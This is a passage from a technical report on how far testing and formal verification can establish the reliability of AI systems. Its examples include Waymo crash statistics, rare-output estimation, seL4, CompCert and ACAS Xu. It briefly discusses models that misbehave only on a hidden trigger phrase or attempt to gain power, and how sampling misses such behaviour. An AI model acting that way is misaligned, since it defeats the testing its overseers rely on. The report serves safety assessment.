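The figures imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference too large to be chance. The company did the analysis itself, but outside researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, it found 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

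The record for serious crashes is also convincing. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be two and a half times the observed rate, but it would still be about a seventh of the human rate.

Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, 271.3 million miles without a death would support an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which only matches the national rate that RAND used. If one was fatal, the limit rises to 1.7. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets, where traffic is slower. The record establishes that these cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do in the same places. It doesn't measure the death rate, but it makes fewer deaths likely, because most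 causes of fatal crashes also cause serious injuries.

The gap is even larger when measured per hour, as in aviation. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's miles amount to about 11 million hours. If a kind of failure has never happened in that time, the record can show only that its rate is below 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the 10⁻⁹ limit for one catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take 75 billion miles without such a failure.

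Waymo's record also depends on where its cars drive. Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate varies much less between cities. The reduction therefore ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and these figures don't show what it would be in a new city. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human figures cover surface streets but not freeways.

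Even in the cities it covers, an average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide poor behaviour in rare situations. A car that drove into a closed road without hitting anything would not add to the crash count. If a car meets a certain kind of road closure once in ten million miles, the fleet would meet it about 27 times in 271 million miles, which is one of the largest test records of any AI system. Even if the cars handled all 27 correctly, their failure rate in that situation could still be as high as about 10%.

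### When the test differs from the use

A test sample also has to resemble the work the system will do. Most AI test sets are not random samples. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that people who build image collections usually choose the categories they want, then fill each one with whatever pictures they can find. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and they have known for decades that it can go wrong in ways that can't be detected from the sample itself. Suppose an AI controls a power grid where ice storms take up one hour in 1,000, but they take up only one hour in 100,000 of the test data. If the controller makes a dangerous error in 1% of storm hours and at no other time, its real failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the test data will give 10⁻⁷. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would make the estimate more precise but leave it 100 times too low.

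The precision of a random sample depends on its size, not on the share of the population it covers. A pollster needs no more respondents for a country of 300 million than for one of 30 million. The number of possible images, which Goldman and Tsotsos also emphasize and put at 10⁴⁰⁰ or more even at moderate resolution, therefore matters less than it seems to. But hardly anyone can draw images at random from everything a camera might see. Testers can come close when a system's inputs pass through one place. For example, all the X-rays that a hospital takes in a year are a fair sample of next year's, provided that little changes, but only for that hospital.

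There is evidence that the mismatch matters even when testers try to avoid it. Image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers built by the same procedure as the originals. Lohn found that accuracy declines gradually as inputs depart from the training data, sometimes about as fast as human accuracy does. That is better than a sudden collapse, but it leaves operators with no clear point at which to declare the test results invalid.

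Changes to the system cause the same difficulty. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, tool, policy or model means retesting whatever the change affects. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much driving this could require. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death that their method required, and the company then updates its software. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no new miles. If they are 99% sure, the new version must drive 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed. The old miles cannot remove the 20% doubt, because the car drove them before the update and they can't reveal what it might have broken. The same figures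 apply to a car that moves to another city.

These results seem severe for small changes, and a company could argue that most of its updates are minor enough to justify 99% or more. But it would have to justify that figure for each update, which is especially hard for a retrained neural network because nobody can list which of its responses have changed.

### Would a million copies settle it?

Popular AI systems run in far greater numbers than any test fleet. A million copies in continuous use accumulate three billion hours in 125 days, enough for the test that would take one machine 340,000 years.

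The public carries the risk during those months. If the true rate were 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁹, the first would come after about an hour of mass deployment on average. Mass deployment would expose a bad system quickly, but only by letting it fail. Releasing the system in stages limits the damage, but the public still carries some risk. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator who knows only that the system has not failed so far has a 50% chance of seeing no failures while total operating time doubles, and a 10% chance while it grows tenfold. Gradual expansion is a sensible way to learn about driverless cars, where a failure harms a few people and the company can then stop. It suits a power grid much less well if the first serious failure could black out a country.

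The hours logged by identical copies are also weaker evidence of reliability than their total suggests, because copies that run at the same time share much of what happens to them. If a fault appears only on a certain date, a million copies running from March to June log three billion hours but test only four months of the calendar. If the date falls outside those months, the testing misses the fault, and all the copies fail together when the date arrives. Lohn notes that identical copies do have one advantage over human operators, since testers can examine a single program in depth but could not examine every operator that way.

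Even ordinary failures tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. When the events were treated as independent, there seemed to be a slight improvement per mile, but after allowing for clustering, the trend was indistinguishable from no change. Such records carry about as much information as half as many independent events. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much a system has run. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they report their crashes but not their driverless miles. For most AI agents, nobody publishes either the number of failures or the amount of use.

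Finally, developers rarely leave a popular system unchanged for four months. If they update the million copies every month, each version runs for about 730 million hours in total, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at best. That is close to the target and might be enough for a system that changed little between updates. The limit also assumes that the operator learns of every serious failure, which is plausible for a crash but less so for bad advice that a user followed without complaint.

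### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If waiting for rare failures takes too long, testers can look for them where they are most likely. Suppose again that ice storms take up one grid hour in 1,000. The overall failure rate is

P(storm) × P(failure in a storm hour) + P(no storm) × P(failure in any other hour)

If storms occupy one hour in a thousand, three million simulated storm hours without a failure support an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per storm hour, so storms contribute at most 10⁻⁹ to the total hourly failure rate. Simulating only storm hours makes this part of the test a thousand times shorter. The other hours still need separate evidence, the simulated storms must resemble real ones, and the testers must know how common storms are. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of concentrated testing for AI agents, with corrupted memories, failing tools and hostile web pages in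 place of storms. Such tests are good at exposing weaknesses, but turning their results into a failure rate is much harder because few people could say how often an agent will encounter a hostile web page over the next year.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods where they could check the answer. They estimated how often tiny language models would choose a particular next word on randomly generated text. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they established by brute force with about four billion samples. They then limited each method to about 65,000 samples, too few for most of these events to appear. One method searched for inputs that produced the rare word and corrected for having favoured them. Another extrapolated from the model's internal scores, which show how close it came to choosing the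 word. Both beat plain sampling, and the search did better. But the models had at most four layers, and the search needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the requests that people send to a chatbot.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied full-sized models without using that description. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They estimated this chance for each question in a modest sample and looked at the largest values. Engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The same theory predicts how the largest values grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues extended this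 trend to forecast the highest chance for any question in a set up to a thousand times larger than their sample. The behaviours they forecast included helping to make dangerous chemicals and attempting to gain power.

A thousandfold extension is useful because a developer who can test a million questions could forecast behaviour across a billion, which is about the scale on which people use the most popular systems. The forecast becomes less certain the further it extends, because the method in effect extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the slope is wrong by 10%, a forecast of how often a behaviour occurs will be off by a factor of two after a thousandfold extension and a factor of four after a millionfold one. An error of that size would be tolerable in most safety work, since even the FAA accepts a factor of three for its strictest limits.

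The error would be worse for a failure that does not follow the trend. The forecast works because milder cases precede the extreme ones. Some questions have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a few have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the pattern continues. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular phrase, questions without that phrase have almost no chance of triggering the behaviour, and the sample contains no trend from which to predict it.

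## What can formal verification prove about software and neural networks?

A proof that covers every input includes any rare phrase that makes a model misbehave, which testing a sample of questions would almost certainly miss. Engineers have completed such proofs for an operating system kernel and a compiler. For neural networks, they have done so mostly when the network is small or few of its inputs vary, and only when someone could specify exactly what the network should do.

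### How engineers prove a program correct

The proof in Section 1 showed that the sorting routine's list stays in order after every insertion. Engineers use the same idea to verify large programs. They choose properties that should always hold, called invariants, and prove that each function preserves them. For example, an operating system may keep its waiting programs in a list where every entry points to the next and previous entries. While a function is adding an entry, some of these links are briefly wrong, so the proof must also show that nothing else uses the list during that time.

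The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can make the whole system fail. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the kernel at three levels in *seL4*. The top level is the specification, which states what each operation does but not how. For instance, when the kernel has to choose the next program to run, the specification allows any program that is ready. The middle level adds the data structures and algorithms, and the bottom level is the 8,700 lines of C code that run on the machine. The team proved that each lower level does only what the level above allows. Many properties proved for the much simpler specification therefore also hold for the C code.

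People wrote the proof for the seL4 kernel by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. A separate, much simpler checker can then recheck the finished proof. The kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, provided that everything the proof assumes to be correct is correct. In 2009 these assumptions covered the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. Later proofs showed that one program running on seL4 can't alter or read another's data without permission, although it might still learn something from how long operations take. Another proof covered the machine instructions for one type of processor, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

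CompCert deals with the compiler directly. It is a compiler for the C language with a proof that covers every program it translates. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes P ⇓ B, in slightly different letters, to mean that program P can run with the observable behaviour B, which includes everything it reads and writes. If M is the machine code that the compiler makes from P, the central property is

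P is safe ⇒ (M ⇓ B ⇒ P ⇓ B)

If the original program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the machine code does only what the original program could have done. This guarantee doesn't cover programs with undefined behavior. It also allows the compiler to stop with an error message, so, as Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, though useless.

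CompCert translates in 14 steps, each with its own proof. For some steps, Leroy recommends proving only a checker that compares the translating code's output with its input. The checker is often simpler than the translating code, and the guarantee is equally strong because the checker rejects any wrong translation. In the version Leroy describes, the proof did not cover the parser at the start or the assembler and linker at the end.

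### The helicopter that survived an attack

In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, took over the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. DARPA's HACMS programme then funded a redesign based on seL4, which the researchers first tried on a quadcopter, according to Cofer (2018). In February 2017, the redesigned helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

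Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain why the attack failed in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The engineers had put the camera software in its own compartment and the code that communicates with the flight computer in others. The hackers had every design document and full control of the camera's compartment, but seL4 provably kept them inside it. The camera software ran on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux, but it could at most send false data to the mission software, which had to check whatever it received.

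An AI agent could take the place of the camera software. On such a system, an agent that planned repairs to the power grid could reach the circuit breakers only through a channel the engineers had provided. The proof would not help if the agent sent a harmful command through that channel and the receiving program accepted it.

Accounts differ on how much the programme proved about the security of the helicopter as a whole, and it did not try to prove that the helicopter flies well. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* lists several system-wide security properties as proved, including protection against malformed messages. Klein and colleagues say the link between their proofs and the security of the whole system remained informal.

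The proofs took a lot of work. Designing and programming seL4 took two person-years, and proving it took 18, or about half a working day for each line of C. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) reports that the correctness proof has more than 20 lines for every line of C, nearly all of them written by hand. But another team needed six person-years to write a comparable kernel without proof, so seL4 took only 3.3 times as much work. CompCert had taken four person-years and 50,000 lines of proof and code by 2011, according to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011).

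Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that verified code costs $200 to $400 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level. Reusing the proofs in a new system like the helicopter takes person-weeks, but a new program of a million lines would cost $200 million to $400 million at these rates, assuming the effort per line stays the same as programs grow.

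### Programs and proofs written by AI

AI has begun to remove the main obstacle, the human labour of writing proofs. Much of this work uses Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results fully in Lean. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by researchers in the field, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had released three related results with Lean proofs hours earlier, but held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished. In January, according to Lean's website, people working with AI had already solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written the proofs in Lean.

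With such a proof, people need to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the checker verifies every step. The author can be a careful mathematician or an AI system that often makes mistakes, since the checker rejects a wrong step from either.

The same applies to programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write programs for 12,504 formal specifications and prove that each program meets its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a system for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. The rate is higher in Dafny than in Lean partly because Dafny searches for much of the proof automatically, whereas in Lean the author has to supply it. On the narrower task of proving Dafny programs correct, AI models had improved from 68% to 96% in a year. These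 figures are from September 2025, before the proofs described above, so today's models probably do better.

A success rate of 27% measures something different from the reliability targets in Section 2, because when the AI system fails, the checker rejects the proof and no program goes into use. A failed attempt takes time and computing power, but the developer can try again.

The danger is a careless specification, like the one in Section 1 that a sorting program could meet by always returning an empty list. *VERINA* (2025) tests whether AI models can write the program, the specification and the proof together. Having a model write all three saves even more labour, but a person then has to check that the specification matches what people want. That is easier than reading the program only if the specification is shorter and clearer.

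With existing software, the program in use may also differ from the one the proof covers. Amazon's cloud business has a language called Cedar for deciding who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The guarantee for the production code therefore rests partly on testing.

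All of this concerns AI that writes conventional programs. Once an AI system has written the grid's emergency program and a checker has accepted the proof, the AI system has no further part in operating the grid, so its reliability no longer matters. If a neural network itself decides which breakers to open, engineers have to prove something about the network. The network is a long calculation with thousands or billions of numbers that training has set, and it contains no functions that a programmer wrote for a purpose and no invariants that anyone had in mind.

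### A proof about two neurons

A very small network shows how such a proof can work. Suppose it receives x, the difference between a line's voltage and its normal value, on a scale from −1 to 1. It returns y, the size of the correction to make. In between are two neurons of the common ReLU type, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

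y = a + b

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. They can start by tracking the range of possible values through the network. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x. This means a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, it allows a and b to both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

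To recover it, the engineers split the first neuron into its two cases:

- If x is zero or more, then a = x, which is at most 1. Since −x is zero or less, b = 0, so y is at most 1.
- If x is zero or less, then a = 0. Now b = −x, which is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

Every possible x belongs to at least one of the cases, so this proves that y is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs.

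There is a shortcut that keeps the connection without splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The shortcut happens to give the exact answer here. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves build up from layer to layer, so engineers usually need to combine the lines with splitting.

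### Why exact answers can take too long

Each split doubles the number of cases. If 300 neurons could each be in either state, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Usually many neurons stay in one state for the whole range of inputs, and those need no split. But no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network, and there is good reason to think none exists.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle, known as SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

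ReLU(c − a − b)

then gives 1 if the condition fails, which happens only when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such neuron for each condition, plus a few more that penalise inputs between 0 and 1. Its output reaches zero for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly check whether any network's output ever reaches zero would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and with it thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Checking a proposed violation is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. Problems with both of these features are called NP-complete.

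This describes the worst case, and practical tools do much better on many networks. They use branch and bound. The tool calculates a bound on the output, and if the bound is tight enough, the proof is finished. Otherwise it splits the range of a neuron or an input and repeats the calculation for each half. Meanwhile it searches for an input that violates the property, which would disprove it.

A verifier's efficiency depends largely on splitting as few neurons as possible. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that first ignores the rule connecting a neuron's input to its output, solves the simpler problem that remains, and then repairs the neurons that break the rule. It splits a neuron only if the repairs aren't enough, and according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), they are enough in many cases. The tool could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could.

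### Proved networks, unsafe aircraft

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a huge table, then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

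In 2017, the verification tool Reluplex proved properties of these networks. One property is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn. Of the ten properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. Some originally took days, and some never finished. By 2025, a competition for verification tools allowed less than two minutes for each problem.

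None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Each covers one piece of advice at one moment, whereas a collision depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises, second by second, for a minute or more. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole sequence was safe. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

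They worked backwards from every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same height, calculating which situations could have led there one second earlier. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. If the chain of earlier situations led back to a starting point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they had found a possible collision and replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

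The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, a slow aircraft began its turn too late to escape a fast intruder. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Bak and Tran proved safety only for the version with rounding, and only if the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 680 to 820 miles an hour. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found another collision at 964 feet per second. Their analysis also checks positions only once a second, so it does not rule out a near miss between two checks. Two aircraft approaching head-on at full speed get 2,400 feet closer in that time. They note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

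Random simulation alone would have made the system look safer. In Bak and Tran's simulations, a near-collision occurred about once in 21 million runs when the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. In 150 million runs at the same height, none occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, so a tester with only the simulations might have declared the higher speeds safe. The backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

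The networks were an early prototype, so these failures are not evidence about any system in service. They do show that a network can satisfy a set of sensible properties and still be far from safe. The rounding trick also works only for systems with few inputs. If each of five inputs can take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations to check. A tiny colour image is made up of 3,072 numbers, so allowing ten values for each would give 10³⁰⁷² combinations.

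### What the best tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate straight-line bounds like those in the two-neuron example, and splits neurons where the bounds are too loose. On the main set of problems, it proved 1,493 properties and found violations of another 1,082. The organisers include many problems with a known violation to test the tools, so the number of violations does not measure how often networks fail.

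The table lists some of the networks that the organisers set.

| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Inputs that vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Slightly reworded sentences get the same classification |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right for a stated kind of encounter |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes do not change the label |
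| Power-flow predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Predicted flows and voltages break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes do not change the label |
| Lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

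A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A network with 67 million parameters and two inputs may be easier to verify than one with 70,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs, because fewer of its neurons can change state. The VGG16 problems start with changes to a single pixel. VGG16, the vision transformers and the power-flow predictor were in a separate set of problems, so none of the 1,493 proofs are about them. The time limits were short, often under two minutes, and a power company could wait longer.

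The power-flow predictor most resembles the grid controller in this report. It receives the demand at each point in a power network and predicts the best way to meet it. Verification has to establish that, for every set of demands close to a given one, the prediction keeps each line and generator within its limits, apart from a small tolerance. Engineers can state this property because the limits and the laws of electricity are already written as equations.

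These tools do not yet offer the certainty that Lean does. Two of the tools that aim to give proofs returned a few wrong or unsupported answers, and a third, which relies on sampling, returned 55 such answers. Sometimes the same input violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded their arithmetic differently. Most tools report only a verdict, so the user has to trust thousands of lines of complicated software. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

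### Properties that nobody can write down

Most proofs about image networks concern robustness. The property is easy to state. If x is a given image and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel value, then

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, label(x′) = label(x)

With ε = 1/255, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down. A small image with 3,072 values then has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ permitted variants, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. The camera's next photograph will differ from the original by much more, so the proof does not cover it. A network can also be perfectly robust and still wrong, for example if it labels a pedestrian as a statue in every variant.

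A car maker would like to prove that the network recognises every pedestrian. That would require a formula that determines from an image's pixels whether the image shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and if one existed, the car could use it instead of the network.

Researchers have tried several substitutes, one of which starts from photographs that people have labelled. In the competition, a simplified object detector must keep finding the same object in a given picture under every small change to the pixels. The proof then covers only those pictures and the small changes to them.

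Another approach is to vary the camera's position or angle, which is more meaningful than varying pixels. One set of problems covers every view from a camera that moves by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. Such changes do happen in the world, but a moving car exceeds these limits almost immediately.

A third approach uses a second neural network to generate images of a scene from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A tool can then try to prove that the network being verified judges the distance correctly for all values of these five inputs within a small range. This replaces thousands of pixels with five inputs that have a clear meaning. However, the image-generating network now serves as the world model, so if it never generates a vehicle half hidden by snow, the proof does not cover that case.

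Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. In several of the competition's control tasks, which have two to six such quantities, the goal is to prove that a system that starts in a certain safe region never leaves it. The proof must cover every possible state within set bounds, not just those near a few examples. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that predict how long a part will last. Some of the networks' properties require the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor readings are in given ranges. Engineers can therefore state, and may be able to prove, properties of an AI system that controls a power grid from voltage and current readings, but not of one that decides from camera pictures whether ice is building up on the lines.

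### Transformers and language models

Chatbots and most AI agents are built on transformers, which are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks. A transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and interval calculations give loose bounds on such products. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, multiplying the two ranges puts x · x between −1 and 1, although a square cannot be negative. A verification tool can split a ReLU neuron into two cases, and the neuron is linear in each. A product remains curved however often the tool splits it, so splitting tightens the bounds without making them exact.

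The competition's two vision transformers show how far verification tools have progressed. The task is to prove that an image's label stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. The designers deliberately kept the networks small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as these networks.

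So far, verification work on language has covered small classifiers rather than the language models that supply their input. In the chatbot problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A separate network with 128 neurons in its hidden layer then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and ask for a proof that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The classifier could be a useful filter in front of a chatbot, since the law may require an honest answer when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But the proof doesn't cover a user's question if the language model turns it into a list outside the box.

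A proof about the language model itself would have to cover its possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten fragments, and agents routinely read thousands of fragments. Each fragment the model writes then becomes part of its next input, so errors in the bounds would build up over a long answer, as they do from layer to layer. One of the competition's tools can handle larger networks by giving only a statistical guarantee based on samples, but such a guarantee has the same limits as testing.

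Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. A tool could in principle check that a model never produces a particular forbidden word, but engineers could not formally state that the model never gives dangerous advice, because whether advice is dangerous depends on who follows it and what happens next. For an agent that operates a power grid, they could avoid this problem by proving something about the commands that reach the breakers. They would then be verifying a conventional program between the agent and the grid, which they already know how to do.

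## What failure rate does a proof justify?

Suppose engineers have proved that the grid's emergency program always brings every line within its limit. If all the proof's assumptions are true, the rate of this kind of failure is zero rather than, say, 10⁻⁹ per hour. But a reliability target applies to the program in actual use, where an assumption may be false. To derive a failure rate from the proof, an assessor has to estimate how likely each assumption is to be false and how often the program would fail if it were.

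### The risk that remains

The remaining risk has four parts.

| Source of failure | Example in the grid's emergency program |
|---|---|
| Checker or other trusted base | The compiler mistranslates one line of the program |
| Specification | It limits the current in each line but omits voltage, so the program may leave a hospital with too little |
| Conditions outside the world model | The model assumes that breakers open on command, but ice has frozen one shut |
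| Hardware | A stray particle changes a number in the computer's memory |

An error in the trusted base or the specification is either there from the first day or not there at all. Its probability, q, expresses how much the assessor doubts the work, and r is the failure rate the error would cause. Frozen breakers and memory faults come and go during operation, so engineers can often measure how frequently they cause failures. Call those two rates w and h. Then

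expected failure rate ≤ q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + w + h

where the first term is for the trusted base and the second for the specification.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification omits a hazard, and that a system with such an omission fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour. The second term alone is then

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The expected failure rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁷, however strong the proof, because the proof does not cover a hazard missing from the specification. That rate is 100 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for one catastrophic failure condition. To meet that limit, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the specification omits no such hazard.

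An expected rate like this averages two very different cases. The imaginary aircraft type in Section 1 flies 50 million hours in total. With these numbers, it has a 99% chance of no accidents from an omitted hazard and a 1% chance of about 500 if it kept flying. In the second case, the first accident would come after about 100,000 hours, and regulators would ground the type long before the 500th. If they grounded it after the second accident, the average would be 0.02 accidents over the life of the fleet, which is below the 0.05 that the 10⁻⁹ limit allows. So a 1% doubt may be tolerable for a system that people can withdraw after its first failures, but not for one whose first failure blacks out a country.

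Failure-free operation also reduces the doubt. If the chance of a hidden error is q and the error would cause failures at an unknown rate r, the expected rate after T hours without a failure is roughly

q · r · e^(−rT)

A large r would probably have caused a failure by then, and a small r does little harm. The expected rate is highest in between, at r = 1/T, where it equals q / (2.72 × T). With q = 1%, about 3.7 million clean hours are enough to bring the expected rate down to 10⁻⁹ whatever r is. A thousand test machines could run for that long in five months, whereas testing alone needs three billion hours for 95% confidence in the same limit. The two results aren't quite equivalent, since one is an average and the other a confidence level, but even a proof that we trust only 99% removes the need for most of the testing. Neither the proof nor the testing covers a hazard that the engineers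 left out of both the specification and the tests.

### Where verified software has failed

The record of verified software gives some idea of how large these doubts should be. One of the most encouraging results comes from CompCert, the verified compiler from Section 6. Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs, compiles them with several compilers and checks whether the results differ. By 2011 its developers had reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers. The bugs in CompCert included six cases of wrong code, all from an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof. The testers then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

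They did find a gap in CompCert's description of one processor. The description allowed a number too large for the 16 bits available in an instruction. The assembler, an unverified program that handles the compiler's output, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. After more than eight months of looking, they had found no mistake in the verified protocols, but they had found 16 bugs elsewhere:

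- Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it arrived in two.
- Three were in the tools that run the verification, and two of these could make the tools pass an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. One specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice.

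Most of these bugs were in a few hundred lines of interface code, a tiny part of the trusted base. The operating system and the core of the proof checker are far larger, but they have far more users to find their faults. Fonseca and colleagues did not search them for bugs. Their testing tool, which concentrates on the interfaces, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Testers found the same pattern in 2026. kirancodes.me describes an attack on lean-zip, a verified program for compressed files, using automatically generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code but exposed two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. A crafted 156-byte file could make the computer write past the end of its allotted memory. The other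 was in the part that opens archives, which accepted whatever size the file gave for its own contents. No specification required it to check that size.

In cryptography, there is a dispute over what counts as a fault in verified code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in libraries from the company Cryspen, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade of projects, bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified parts while large verified parts have stayed free of them. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), answered by pointing to three bugs in what it considers the verified code, two of them in the mathematical specification.

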